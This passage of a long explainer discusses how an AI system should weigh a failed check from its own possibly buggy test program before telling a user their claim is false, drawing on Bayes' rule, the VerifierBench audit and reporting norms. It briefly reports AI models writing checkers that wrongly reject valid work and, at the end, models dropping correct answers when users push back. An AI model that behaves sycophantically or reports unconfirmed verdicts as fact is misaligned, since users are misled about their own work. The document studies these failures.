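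Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also told GPT-4.1 to treat code and its output "only as helpful hints" and to derive the solution by mathematical reasoning. GPT-5 rated the resulting solutions better than those of the ordinary tool-using version in 52.7% of comparisons, but the share of GPT-4.1's final answers that were correct fell from 27.0% to 25.1%.

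## How far should a failed check lower confidence in the claim?

How much a FAIL should lower confidence in a claim depends on how much more often the checker returns FAIL for wrong claims than for correct ones, and on how likely the claim was to be correct before the test. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, combines the two.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The rule is simplest with *odds*, the chance that the claim is correct divided by the chance that it is wrong. A claim that you believe at 90% has odds of 9 to 1, and one that you believe at 5% has odds of 1 to 19. After a FAIL,

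$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \div \frac{P(\text{FAIL} \mid \text{wrong})}{P(\text{FAIL} \mid \text{correct})}.$$

The fraction is the *likelihood ratio* of a FAIL. After a PASS, you multiply the odds by P(PASS | correct) / P(PASS | wrong). Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, stresses that one PASS can't raise the odds by more than this ratio, no matter how the claim was produced. A checker with a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, as a coin toss would.

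### A checker that may have a bug

Suppose the checker has a bug with probability b. A buggy checker returns FAIL with probability f, whether or not the claim is correct, and a sound checker is always right. This is a version of the model in *Bayesian networks and the problem of unreliable instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2002), where a scientific instrument either reports the truth or gives random readings, and the scientist doesn't know which.

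A correct claim gets a FAIL only from a buggy checker, with probability bf. A wrong claim gets one from every sound checker and from some of the buggy ones, with probability 1 − b + bf. The two ratios are therefore

$$L_{\text{FAIL}} = \frac{1-b+bf}{bf}, \qquad L_{\text{PASS}} = \frac{1-bf}{b(1-f)}.$$

With b = 0.2 and f = 0.9, a wrong claim fails 98% of the time and a correct one 18%, so a FAIL is 5.4 times as likely for a wrong claim as for a correct one. A correct claim passes 82% of the time and a wrong one 2%, so a PASS is 41 times as likely for a correct claim. The table shows how much each result should change confidence in a claim. An extra column covers a checker whose author has cut b to 0.02 by testing it.

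| Confidence before the check | After FAIL (b = 0.2) | After FAIL (b = 0.02) | After PASS (b = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **90%** | 62% | 14% | 99.7% |
| **50%** | 16% | 2% | 98% |
| **5%** | 1% | 0.1% | 68% |

In the first row, the claim is still more likely right than wrong after the untested checker rejects it. An assistant that said "your formula is false" after every FAIL would be wrong 62% of the time with the untested checker and 14% of the time with the tested one.

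The same calculation shows how much a FAIL should count against the claim and how much against the checker. Duhem left that judgment to good sense. If the claim had a 90% chance of being correct before the check, the FAIL raises the probability of a bug in the checker from 20% to 69%. If it had a 5% chance, the probability of a bug barely changes, to about 19%, because a sound checker would probably return FAIL too.

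When f is close to 1, the ratio for a FAIL is roughly 1/b. If one checker in five has a bug, a FAIL divides the odds that the claim is correct by about five, even if the checker uses exact arithmetic. An exact check rules out the claim only if the check itself is sound. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) makes a similar point about estimates of catastrophic risk. Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and in that case a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, the overall chance is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

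The value of 0.2 for b is an assumption. Ord and colleagues collected error rates for human work that vary widely. They considered one mistake per thousand simple calculations a reasonable guess, but cited audits that found error rates of around 88% for spreadsheets in real use. A standard search routine in Java, though short and heavily used, had a bug for nine years before anyone found it, because the bug appeared only with very large lists.

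### Why a buggy equality test usually fails

The value of 0.9 for f comes from reasoning about exact identities, not from a measurement. If a bug changes one of two quantities that should be equal, it can produce countless values, only one of which matches the other quantity, as with the Jacobian determinant. A wrong identity can pass only if a bug happens to cancel the error in the claim, which is why a PASS is such strong evidence for the claim in this model.

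Some bugs preserve an equality, such as comparing a quantity with itself, looping over an empty list or allowing too large a tolerance. The value of f should therefore be below 1, and a PASS is more informative when these bugs are rarer. The ratio for a PASS would be about 400 with f = 0.99 and 9 with f = 0.5. The ratio for a FAIL would change much less, from about 5 to 9.

In *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau objects to Bovens and Hartmann's assumption that an unreliable source gives random reports. The objection applies strongly to software. The faulty odd-number loop's output depends on the claim and is the same on every run, so running it again adds no evidence.

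If buggy checkers instead reject every correct claim but only half of the wrong ones, then with b = 0.2 the ratio for a FAIL drops slightly, from 5.4 to 4.5, but the ratio for a PASS drops from 41 to 8. It is therefore safer to conclude that a FAIL from an untested checker is fairly weak evidence than to rely on any particular figure for a PASS.

A second checker helps if its errors are independent of the first one's. Two independent FAILs would lower confidence in a claim from 90% to 23%, while one would lower it only to 62%. If both programs contain the same misreading of the claim, the second FAIL adds no evidence.

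More FAILs from one checker can raise confidence in the claim. Bovens and Hartmann found that when an instrument reports that a second consequence of a hypothesis holds, confidence in the hypothesis sometimes falls, because repeated positive reports suggest that the instrument gives them whether or not they are true. Similarly, suppose a user brings a table of a hundred computed values and is unlikely to have got more than one or two wrong. If the checker rejects two, the table may well contain mistakes, but if it rejects all hundred, a bug in the checker is the better explanation.

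### When a FAIL is stronger than a PASS

So far a PASS has been much more informative than a FAIL, the opposite of Popper's asymmetry, because a sound checker of an exact identity never misses an error. But for a universal claim, even a sound checker tries only some cases and may miss a counterexample.

Suppose a sound checker misses the counterexample half the time. With b = 0.2 and f = 0.9 as before, a wrong claim now fails 58% of the time (40% from sound checkers and 18% from buggy ones) and passes 42% of the time. A correct claim still fails 18% of the time and passes 82%. The likelihood ratio is about 3.2 for a FAIL and 2.0 for a PASS, so a FAIL is now the stronger evidence, although both are weaker than before. A claim believed at 90% falls to 74% after a FAIL, and one believed at 50% rises only to 66% after a PASS.

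The ratios for a FAIL and a PASS are equal when a sound checker misses 20% of counterexamples. In general, a FAIL is stronger evidence than a PASS if the checker passes wrong claims more often than it fails correct ones. For a conjecture like Pólya's, a check of the first few thousand cases would almost certainly miss the first exception, so the ratio for a PASS would be close to 1.

*Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an economist's account of using AI agents in theoretical research, treats neither a reported fault nor a passed check as conclusive. The economist investigated every fault that the checking agent reported, since some turned out to be mismatched conventions or demands for unnecessary generality. A claim that held up under the agent's checks still wasn't proven. Some of the numerical checks had used only one set of random numbers, which can miss a fault that another set would reveal.

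All these figures are for a FAIL whose witness nobody has confirmed by hand.

Some buggy checkers pass nearly everything. If f is 0.1 instead of 0.9, the two original factors are reversed. A FAIL then lowers the odds that the claim is right by a factor of 41, and a PASS raises them by a factor of only 5.4. If buggy checkers never return FAIL, a single FAIL proves that the claim is wrong. So an assistant needs to know how often its checker is likely to go wrong and whether it would then tend to return FAIL or PASS.

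Language models that grade answers directly, without writing a program, tend to be too lenient. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes a model that graded 500 answers to maths problems, wrongly accepting 168 and wrongly rejecting 81. In one case the correct answer was −50, and the model accepted a response that had left the answer box empty. A program with fixed rules wrongly accepted none of the 500 but wrongly rejected 52. It failed 0.028672, for instance, because it expected the same number as the fraction 448/15625. (These are shares of all 500 answers, so they don't give likelihood ratios. For that, one would need to know how many of the answers were correct.)

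*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such graders, mentions a stricter model that accepts only 2.0% of incorrect answers but rejects 39.2% of correct ones. A FAIL from this model multiplies the odds that the answer is wrong by about 2.5, while a PASS multiplies the odds that it is right by about 30.

### Likelihood ratios from VerifierBench

The VerifierBench results of Yin and colleagues also yield likelihood ratios. GPT-6 Astra's checkers accepted 67.4% of valid solutions and rejected 94.6% of invalid ones. If every other solution had received the opposite decision, the ratios would be

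$$L_{\text{FAIL}} = \frac{94.6}{100-67.4} \approx 2.9, \qquad L_{\text{PASS}} = \frac{67.4}{100-94.6} \approx 12.5.$$

Both ratios are lower bounds. Some of the 32.6% of valid solutions that didn't pass got no decision, for example because the checker crashed. The share that received a FAIL is therefore 32.6% or less, and dividing by a smaller number gives a larger ratio. The same applies to the 5.4% of invalid solutions that the checkers didn't reject. These percentages weight all tasks equally. Weighting all solutions equally instead gives ratios of 2.7 and 9.7.

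The averages hide large differences between types of task:

| GPT-6 Astra's checkers | FAIL ratio (at least) | PASS ratio (at least) | A 90% claim after FAIL (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Function calls** | 12.5 | 9.5 | 42% |
| **Final state** | 1.4 | 16 | 86% |
| **Software patches** | 4.5 | 31 | 67% |
| **All tasks** | 2.9 | 12.5 | 76% |

For final-state tasks, a FAIL from one of the best models available should barely lower someone's confidence in the claim, but for function calls it should make a confident person doubtful.

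A FAIL is such weak evidence overall mainly because of all-reject checkers. In the extra set of Astra checkers described earlier, the ratios were about 2.6 for a FAIL and 13 for a PASS. Without the 75 checkers that rejected everything, the FAIL ratio rises to about 28. The PASS ratio stays the same, because an all-reject checker never returns a PASS. About a third of Astra's checkers rejected everything, and the simple model with b = 1/3 and f = 1 gives a FAIL ratio of 3, close to the overall 2.6.

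It would be a mistake to apply the figure of 2.9 to a new theorem, because the ratio varies ninefold between types of agent task and could easily be different again for mathematics. The ratio also depends on which wrong solutions the checkers face. Yin and colleagues made many of their wrong solutions by leaving out a required step or trying to trick the checker, whereas a wrong theorem may be false only in a rare special case. The benchmark does show how to convert error rates into likelihood ratios, and it shows that the ratio for a FAIL can be small even for a leading model.

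### How likely was the claim to begin with?

A user and an assistant can agree on how reliable a checker is and still disagree about the claim. If the user thought the claim was 90% likely to be true and the assistant thought it was 5% likely, the same FAIL should lower those figures to 62% and 1%. Both reasoned correctly from different *priors*, the probabilities they gave the claim before the check. So when the assistant tells the user that the claim is false, its conclusion depends on its prior as well as its test.

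There are good reasons to start with low confidence in an extraordinary claim. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real*, an online essay for people who believe they have made a discovery with a chatbot's help, argues that many more people have fooled themselves this way than have found something real, and that most new scientific ideas, including those of professionals, turn out to be wrong. The essay gives no base rate, and without one, choosing between a starting confidence of 5% and 0.1% is largely guesswork.

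A claim that was unlikely beforehand can remain doubtful after it passes a very accurate test. *Bayesian Statistics in Software Engineering* (2016) describes a hypothetical tool that checks programs for a certain kind of error and is right 99% of the time. If only 1% of programs are free of that error, a program that passes has a 50% chance of being one of them.

The prior shouldn't depend only on how surprising the claim sounds. Each piece of evidence that the user brings has its own likelihood ratio, and a useful question is how often someone with a wrong claim would have had the same evidence:

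- **A proof.** People with wrong theorems usually have proofs too, so the existence of a long proof says little. A short proof whose steps the assistant has checked one by one says much more. A proof that Lean has accepted should raise confidence close to certainty, provided that the formal statement matches the claim.
- **Expertise.** A specialist is less likely than a newcomer to overlook a standard objection. But the assistant usually can't confirm who the user is, and expertise counts for less if the assistant can inspect the work itself. It also overlaps with the proof, since experts write better proofs, so the assistant shouldn't count both at full strength.
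- **An independent check.** If the user has already tested an identity with a separate program, that PASS may be stronger evidence than the assistant's FAIL. Using the ratios of 41 and 5.4, a claim that started at 50% would end at 88% after both results.

The last figure holds only if the user's program is as reliable as the assistant's and doesn't share its mistakes, and if the user would have reported a FAIL. Many people would instead keep debugging their program until it agreed with the claim, so a PASS from the user should get somewhat less weight. An assistant that expects the claim to be false may look for bugs only after a PASS, so its FAIL can deserve less weight too.

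Two passing checks can make a very surprising claim credible. Someone who gave Alpöge's counterexample a 1% chance of being correct should have raised that to 29% after one exact PASS and to 94% after a second, independent one.

### When is a refutation worth stating?

Even if the claim is probably wrong, telling the user so may not be worth the risk. Let p be the probability that the claim is correct after the FAIL. Let R be the cost of refuting a correct claim, and W the cost of failing to refute a wrong one. Stating the refutation has an expected cost of pR, and holding it back has an expected cost of (1 − p)W. The assistant should therefore state it only if

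$$pR < (1-p)W, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p < \frac{W}{W+R}.$$

If calling a correct result wrong is as harmful as accepting a wrong one, the assistant should call the result wrong only when the probability that it is correct, given the failed check, is below 50%. If calling a correct result wrong is nine times as harmful, that probability has to be below 10%.

Combining this threshold with the likelihood ratio gives the highest prior at which one FAIL is enough:

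| FAIL ratio | Equal costs | False refutation nine times as costly |
|---|---|---|
| **2.9 (Astra on VerifierBench)** | 74% | 24% |
| **5.4 (b = 0.2)** | 84% | 38% |
| **55 (b = 0.02)** | 98% | 86% |

People will disagree about R and W, and both also depend on the user. R is higher for someone who would abandon years of correct work, and W is higher for someone in Allan Brooks's position.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues propose the same threshold for language models in general. Tests would include an instruction to answer only if the model is more than t confident. A correct answer scores one point, "I don't know" scores zero, and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. With t = 0.9, the penalty is nine points, so guessing raises the expected score only above 90% confidence. By this rule, an assistant should call a result wrong only if p is below 10%, as above.

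Stating the threshold doesn't ensure that a model will follow it. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that an earlier attempt to train models on such targets failed to make them behave differently at different values of t, and proposes a new training method to fix this. An assistant would also need a realistic estimate of p, which is hard to make if it doesn't know how often its checkers are wrong.

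The assistant's third option is to test the checker before saying anything definite. Doctors have a similar choice. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. The doctor should withhold treatment if the probability is below the lower threshold, treat immediately if it is above the upper one, and run a diagnostic test first if it is in between.

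Suppose further testing would settle whether the claim is correct. Let p be the probability that it is correct, R the harm of refuting a correct claim, W the harm of failing to refute a wrong one, and c the effort of testing, all measured on the same scale. Testing is worthwhile if c is less than both pR and (1 − p)W, so p must lie between c/R and 1 − c/W. If R is nine times W and c is a tenth of W, that range is about 1.1% to 90%. In practice, testing the checker often doesn't fully settle the question, which narrows the range. But writing a few more lines of code takes an assistant very little effort, which widens it again.

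A FAIL from the untested checker lowers confidence in a claim from 5% to 0.96%. With these costs, that is just under the lower limit, so the assistant can refute the claim immediately. The same FAIL lowers 50% to 16% and 90% to 62%, and in those cases the assistant should test the checker first.

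## How should the verdict be worded before the checker has been tested?

Until an assistant has tested its checker, it should report a FAIL as a disagreement between its program and the user's claim. Whether it can later say something stronger depends on how the checker does in those tests and on whether anyone confirms the witness.

### How to test a checker

To test a checker, an assistant runs it on controls. Nobody knows the answer for a new claim, so the controls, whose answers must be known, have to be other statements of the same form. The program must therefore take the statement as an input. The faulty odd-number loop could be rewritten like this:

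```python
def check(term, formula):
    for n in range(1, 101):
        total = sum(term(k) for k in range(1, n))
        if total != formula(n):
            return f"FAIL at n={n}: {total} != {formula(n)}"
    return "PASS"
```

print(check(lambda k: 2*k - 1, lambda n: n**2))          # the claim: FAIL
print(check(lambda k: k,       lambda n: n*(n + 1)//2))  # true control: FAIL
print(check(lambda k: k,       lambda n: n*(n - 1)//2))  # false control: PASS
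```

The true control is the textbook formula 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2. The checker rejects it, so the checker is wrong, whether or not the user's claim is true. The false control replaces n + 1 with n − 1, which gives the wrong sum even at n = 1. The checker accepts it because the loop leaves out the last number. If the loop runs to n + 1 instead, the claim and the true control pass and the false control fails.

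A false control can easily be too crude to reveal a bug. If the assistant had used n(n + 1), both the faulty loop and the repaired one would have rejected it, and the assistant would have learned nothing about the bug. The most useful false controls contain the same error that a likely bug would produce.

True controls can also be too easy. Suppose an assistant tests the determinant of Alpöge's map with the program described earlier, which estimates derivatives by taking small steps. It might first try the map that sends every point to itself, whose determinant is 1. The program gets this almost exactly right, because there are no large numbers to cancel. A harder control replaces x with u = x + y³, then y with v = y + u³, and leaves z alone. Each step adds to one coordinate something that depends only on the others, so the determinant is again 1 everywhere. At (10, 10, 10), the exact calculation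 is

$$918{,}090{,}001 - 918{,}090{,}000 = 1.$$

With steps of one millionth, the program gives more than 200. The assistant doesn't need to know anything about Alpöge's map to see from this that it can't trust the program at this point.

To test the checker on a false claim, the assistant could change the last term of the map from x³z to 2x³z. The determinant would still be −2 at the origin but would be 1 at (1, 0, 1), so a sound checker must reject the claim that the determinant is constant.

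A checker may accept one correct case and reject another that differs only in ways that don't matter. Yin and colleagues describe a task in which an agent had to cancel bookings. GPT-5.6 Sol, working in Codex, wrote a checker that required the text of the function calls to be valid JSON, a common data format, although the task didn't ask for this. The model's test used calls that had already been processed, so it never triggered this requirement. The checker rejected all seven valid solutions. A checker that the same model wrote in another harness accepted all seven, and both checkers rejected all 20 invalid solutions.

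In another task, a tool for analysing DNA had an optional setting that defaulted to "insertion". Qwen3.7 Plus wrote a checker that treated a missing setting as blank. In its own tests, it always filled in the setting. A test that left the setting out would have exposed the mistake.

Variations can help even when nobody knows the right answer. The determinant of a map doesn't depend on the step size a program uses to estimate it. If the program gives very different values for two step sizes, it is unreliable, whether or not the user is right. Software testers call this kind of check *metamorphic testing*.

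In **mutation testing**, the assistant damages the checker on purpose, for example by deleting one condition, and runs the controls again. If no result changes, the controls don't test that condition. Astra's checker for the Django bug, described earlier, banned changes to any file called `__init__.py`. If Astra had deleted the ban, its correct patch to `query.py` would still have passed, and its incorrect patch would probably still have failed. Astra would then have learned that its controls did not test the ban.

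Yin and colleagues count a mutation as detected only if the original checker and the damaged one return different decisions on the same case. A crash doesn't count, because a program that crashed would look different from the original no matter which line contained the damage.

Controls can show that the code works, but the assistant may still have misunderstood the user. If it reads "the first n odd numbers" as "the odd numbers up to n", its checker can pass every control and still test the wrong statement. To catch this, the assistant traces every condition in the checker to the words in the user's statement that require it.

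Suppose a user writes a program that finds the three shortest routes between two cities, and the checker compares its list with a reference list. If two routes are equally long, the checker rejects a correct answer that lists them in the other order. The user didn't mention ties, so the assistant should remove the order requirement or ask the user about it. Astra could have found several bugs this way. Two of its checkers for Matplotlib, a plotting library, rejected any change to the folder with the 3D graphics code. The task allowed such changes, and each checker rejected all four valid patches.

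### The audit behind VerifierBench

Yin and colleagues had to test checkers themselves before they could test models. They began with 267 tasks from public benchmarks. Each task came with a checker that the benchmark's creators had supplied, and the researchers planned to use these to judge the ones that models wrote. They put each checker and its set of solutions through six checks:

- They ran the checker on every solution and compared its decision with the label the solution had received when they made it.
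- They ran it again from the same starting state to see if its decision changed.
- They linked each recorded decision to the exact version of the checker and the solution that produced it.
- They looked for pairs of solutions that gave the checker identical information but had opposite labels.
- They confirmed that the solutions would expose three useless checkers: one that accepts everything, one that rejects everything, and one that accepts only the reference solution.
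- They damaged the checker in up to 11 ways, depending on the benchmark, and required at least one solution to receive a different decision each time.

They removed 45 tasks (17%) because of faults in the existing materials, including all 37 tasks from one benchmark, Terminal-Bench. In 35 of those 37, the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes. In another, the checker looked for an unwanted pop-up in a web browser, but reported that there was no pop-up if the browser failed to start. The checker for the last task gave different verdicts on the same solution in repeated runs.

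A patch that did nothing could get full marks on three SWE-bench tasks because of errors in reading test reports. Five function-calling tasks had answer keys that conflicted with the rules on default settings.

So at least 39 of the 45 faults let bad work pass. The checkers that models wrote had the opposite problem and mostly rejected good work. An assistant therefore needs both kinds of control even if it is worried only about false refutations, because a checker loosened until the true control passes may accept anything.

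The fifth check is useful in conversation because a single true control exposes a checker that really rejects everything. All-reject checkers produced about nine in ten of the false rejections in VerifierBench, so this one test might seem enough to prevent most of them.

It would probably prevent fewer than that. Half of the 16 faulty checkers discussed earlier had accepted the model's own correct solution, because a control passes when it shares the checker's assumptions. The model submitted the other half without ever seeing them accept a correct solution. A control helps only if the assistant refuses to rely on the checker until the control passes. Yin and colleagues recommend testing both a correct solution and permitted variations, but they didn't test whether this advice works.

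### What the assistant can say at each stage

Suppose a user brings Alpöge's map but mistypes the last term as 2x³z, so the claim that the determinant is always −2 is false. The assistant doesn't know this yet. The first three rows of the table show what it could say as it learns more. The last row needs a different example.

| What the assistant has done | What it can say |
|---|---|
| **The code ran and disagrees** | "My program gives a determinant of 1 at (1, 0, 1), where you claim −2. I haven't tested the program, so the mistake could be mine." |
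| **The disagreement survives controls** | "My program is right about three maps with known determinants, but it still gives 1 at (1, 0, 1). I suspect an error in your map, or in my copy of it." |
| **The assistant has confirmed the witness by hand or in exact arithmetic** | "The determinant of your map at (1, 0, 1) is exactly 1, not −2. Your result is false as you stated it." |
| **There is a proof of the refutation** | "Every square leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 4, so two squares can't add up to a number that leaves 3. Your result is false." |

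Only the last two justify the words "your result is false". At the second stage, the checker has done well on other statements, but it may still fail on this one. For instance, the assistant may have copied the map incorrectly, which controls with other maps wouldn't reveal. Testing the checker still makes the FAIL much stronger evidence, as the calculations in the last section showed, so "I suspect an error" is fair.

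At the third stage, the user can do the calculation without the program. The nine derivatives at (1, 0, 1) are small whole numbers:

$$\det\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 & 1 \\ 3 & 7 & 3 \\ -4 & -3 & -2 \end{pmatrix} = -3(-6+12) + (-9+28) = 1.$$

Before saying "false", the assistant has to confirm that the formula is the one the user wrote and that the witness meets every condition of the claim, because even an exact calculation can test the wrong statement. The words "as you stated it" also matter, because in this example the user made a typing mistake and the result they meant is true.

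One confirmed counterexample proves that a claim about every case is false, so for such claims the third and fourth stages are the same. The fourth stage is necessary for claims that something exists. If a user claims that some number one less than a multiple of 4 is the sum of two squares, a program can search for years without refuting the claim. The one-sentence argument in the table refutes it by ruling out every candidate.

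Some claims can't get past the second stage. If a user claims that a new routine is twice as fast as the old one, no exact calculation will settle it. The assistant can report the two times it measured and the computer and data it used, and say that it couldn't reproduce the speed-up.

An apparent exception follows from the calculations in the last section, where a FAIL from an untested checker can justify refuting a claim that the assistant already considered very unlikely. But that conclusion rests mostly on the assistant's earlier beliefs, and the assistant should say so: "I think this is almost certainly wrong, mainly because a formula like this would break encryption that experts have attacked for decades. My program also disagrees with it, but I haven't tested the program." The user can then dispute the argument about encryption. If the assistant says only that a test failed, the user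 may spend a week on the code instead.

### What an early report should contain

An assistant that can test its checker in a minute should do so before it replies. But sometimes the next check takes hours, or depends on something that only the user knows. In these cases the assistant has to report an unresolved failure, and the report should contain four things:

- the exact statement that the program tested, including the range and the conditions
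- the witness, with the value that the claim predicts and the value that the program found
- what the assistant hasn't tested yet
- the next check, and who will do it

The assistant should say what it tested, which input failed, that the matter is still open, and how it could be settled. Saying what was tested lets the user spot a specification error without reading code. For example, a user whose claim stopped at n = 39 can see the mistake in "I tested whether n² + n + 41 is prime for n from 0 to 40." Naming the failing input lets the user check that case by hand, which they can't do if the assistant says only that "the test failed for some inputs."

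Suppose that a user brings Alpöge's correct map, and the assistant's program estimates a determinant of about −1.56 million at (10, 10, 10). A bad reply would be:

> Unfortunately, this isn't a valid counterexample. I checked your map numerically, and the determinant is not constant. At (10, 10, 10) it is about −1,560,000. Many people have made mistakes with this conjecture since 1939, so this is no reason to be discouraged. Would you like help finding the error in your algebra?

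The reply contains a true report of what the program printed, but the assistant treats an estimate as the determinant itself. It mentions neither the method nor the lack of testing. It offers to help find the error in the user's algebra, where there isn't one, and the mention of other people's failures makes the verdict sound more likely without adding any evidence about this map. A better reply to the same run would be:

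> I tried to check that the determinant of your map is −2 everywhere, but my program gave about −1,560,000 at (10, 10, 10). The program estimates the derivatives, and I haven't tested it on a map with a known determinant, so this may well be rounding or another mistake of mine. I haven't checked your three points yet. Next I'll calculate the determinant exactly. I wouldn't change the formula based on this result.

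The last sentence is needed because users may try to fix a correct result so that it passes a faulty test. Meta's engineers got a similarly worded question instead of a verdict, as described earlier. In this case the assistant could do better by running the exact calculation, which is quick in SymPy, and telling the user that the determinant is −2.

The program's output could include the same warning. If the checker prints "FAIL at n=1: 0 != 1 (no control has passed yet)", the assistant reads the caveat together with the result. Some indirect evidence supports this idea. When Yang and colleagues labeled the reliability of web search results "low" or "high", all the models they tested were less likely to adopt false information labeled "low". The effect was modest, and nobody seems to have tried such labels on the output of code.

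### The neutrinos that seemed too fast

The OPERA team's announcement of faster-than-light neutrinos is a well-known example of an early report. The team reported a significance of about six standard deviations, which means chance alone would produce such a result around once in a billion times. But that figure accounted only for the errors the team had thought of.

OPERA's paper had all four elements above. The physicists described what they had measured, gave the expected and observed times, and acknowledged that an unknown fault might explain the difference. They said they would keep looking and deliberately offered no interpretation of the result.

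The checks that followed also show why passing one control isn't enough. CERN first sent the neutrinos in long pulses, and some physicists suspected that the team had misjudged when each neutrino left within its pulse. In the autumn of 2011, CERN sent much shorter pulses, which removed this source of error. The neutrinos still seemed to arrive about 60 billionths of a second early. The second measurement relied on the same faulty cable as the first, so it couldn't have exposed the fault.

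Besides the loose cable, the team later found a clock problem that had partly offset the cable's effect. Cosmic rays could have served as a good control all along. Some of their particles pass through both OPERA and another detector in the same underground laboratory, and the average time between the two signals should have stayed the same from year to year. When physicists compared the records, they found that it had shifted by about 73 billionths of a second in 2008 and returned to normal once the team had fixed the equipment. This comparison showed that OPERA's timing was wrong without assuming anything about the speed of neutrinos.

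Despite the team's careful wording, newspapers around the world asked whether Einstein had been wrong, and two of the project's leaders resigned in March 2012 after colleagues voted on a motion of no confidence. Some physicists thought the team should have waited, while others thought it had behaved as scientists should by asking for help.

An assistant has less excuse for reporting early than the OPERA collaboration had in 2011, when it announced apparently faster-than-light neutrinos before finding a loose cable. The assistant can usually run a control within seconds. It also reports to only one user, so newspapers won't sensationalize a cautious report, but hundreds of physicists won't help look for the fault either.

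### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents on how their models should behave, and both companies ask for much the same thing on this question. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) tells models to be forthright about their "knowledge, confidence, capabilities, and actions". It also treats deliberately withholding information as a form of lying if the information would materially change the user's understanding of the truth. The fact that a checker has never passed a control is information of this kind.

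The Spec also gives advice on ambiguous requests. Someone who asks about colleges in Rochester probably means the city in New York, but may mean the one in Minnesota. OpenAI wants the model to answer for New York and mention the assumption, so that the user can correct it. An assistant that states exactly what its program tested also lets the user correct its assumptions.

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a later update to the Spec, in August 2026, added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The clarification could cause trouble if a model accepts a faulty checker's verdict, because it would then treat a user's true theorem as a false premise.

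Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models asks Claude to be "calibrated", which includes conveying neither more nor less confidence than it has. It also asks Claude not to create false impressions through technically true statements, selective emphasis or misleading implications. This rules out a reply like "I ran your formula through a test and it failed at n = 1", which is true in the case of the faulty odd-number loop, but which most people would take to mean that the formula is wrong.

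Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants its models to hedge everything. Anthropic lists needless caveats among the habits that make Claude "more annoying and less useful", and it calls deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy or placate someone "epistemic cowardice". It wants Claude to engage critically with speculative ideas instead of offering empty validation. OpenAI tells its models not to change their position merely to agree with the user. So an assistant that has confirmed a counterexample should say plainly that the claim is false, even if the user hoped it was true.

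Under another passage in Anthropic's constitution, Claude may explore freely in its reasoning, but its final answer shouldn't contradict that reasoning or depart from it. By that standard, a model that notices a conflict with its code's output, as many did in the experiments by Yang and colleagues, should tell the user.

These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Spec as a target, not a claim that the company's models already meet it. Neither company's rules mention an untested checker, so how a model applies them to a failed run depends on its training.

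### The costs of hedging

If an assistant attaches the same warning to every failed test, users will learn to skip it. They may also ignore a correct refutation, which can be as harmful as believing a false one. Someone like Allan Brooks might read "my program may have a bug" as permission to carry on.

A better hedge is specific and temporary. "I haven't tested this program on a known formula" describes one missing step, and the assistant should remove the sentence after completing that step. If the control passes and the assistant confirms the witness, the next message contains no hedge. Users can then learn that a verdict without a warning has been checked, which they can't learn from an assistant that ends every message by saying that AI can make mistakes.

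Some evidence suggests that the wording of a hedge matters. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with them less often and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that weren't statistically significant. This suggests that an assistant should say "my program may be wrong" instead of "there is some uncertainty about this result". However, the participants were answering medical questions, not hearing a verdict on their own work, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with faulty test programs.

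Readers may not interpret words such as "probably" as the writer intended. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) asked people in 24 countries to interpret sentences from reports by the UN's climate panel, which uses phrases like "very likely" for defined ranges of probability. Readers took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Adding the numerical range beside the words helped. An assistant could also give a number, but it rarely has a good basis for one because it doesn't know how often its checkers are wrong. Saying that it hasn't tested the checker gives the user more reliable information.

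In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of AI answers, and that longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. People judged accuracy better when the wording reflected the model's own confidence. A page of analysis about why the user's theorem fails could make a FAIL from an untested checker more convincing than it should be, so an early report should be short, and the assistant should explain the user's supposed mistake only after confirming that there is one.

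Testing also takes time. A control for a formula needs only a few lines of code and a few seconds, which is little compared with the month that a user might lose to a false refutation. Testing is a greater burden when a program takes hours to run or the environment limits the number of runs, as in VerifierBench. Yin and colleagues suggest that a model should reserve some of its runs for testing the final checker. They also warn that a blocked test leaves the question open, so an assistant that runs out of attempts should report that it couldn't finish the test.

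If the checker returns a witness that is easy to calculate by hand or in exact arithmetic, confirming it first may be quicker than building controls, and it is more conclusive. If the calculation shows that the user's result holds for the witness, the checker has a bug. If it shows that the result fails, and the witness meets all the conditions of the claim, the assistant can say "your result is false" without building controls. Controls are most useful when the witness is too large or complicated to confirm directly, or when the program returns FAIL without a witness.

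## How is the bug found when the user disputes the verdict?

A user who believes in a result will often object when an assistant says it is wrong. The assistant handles the objection badly if it withdraws the verdict just because the user disagrees, or defends it just because the program printed FAIL. Either way, nobody looks at the code, so the bug remains.

The user's objection is a good reason to inspect the test code, but it is weak evidence about which side is right, because people with wrong results also object, often just as confidently.

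### Giving in

*Sycophancy* usually means telling users what they want to hear. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) describes the relevant form, in which a model drops a correct answer because the user pushed back without offering new evidence. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites research from 2023 and 2024 in which asking "Are you sure?" made chat models abandon 10% to 80% of their correct answers, depending on the model and the wording.

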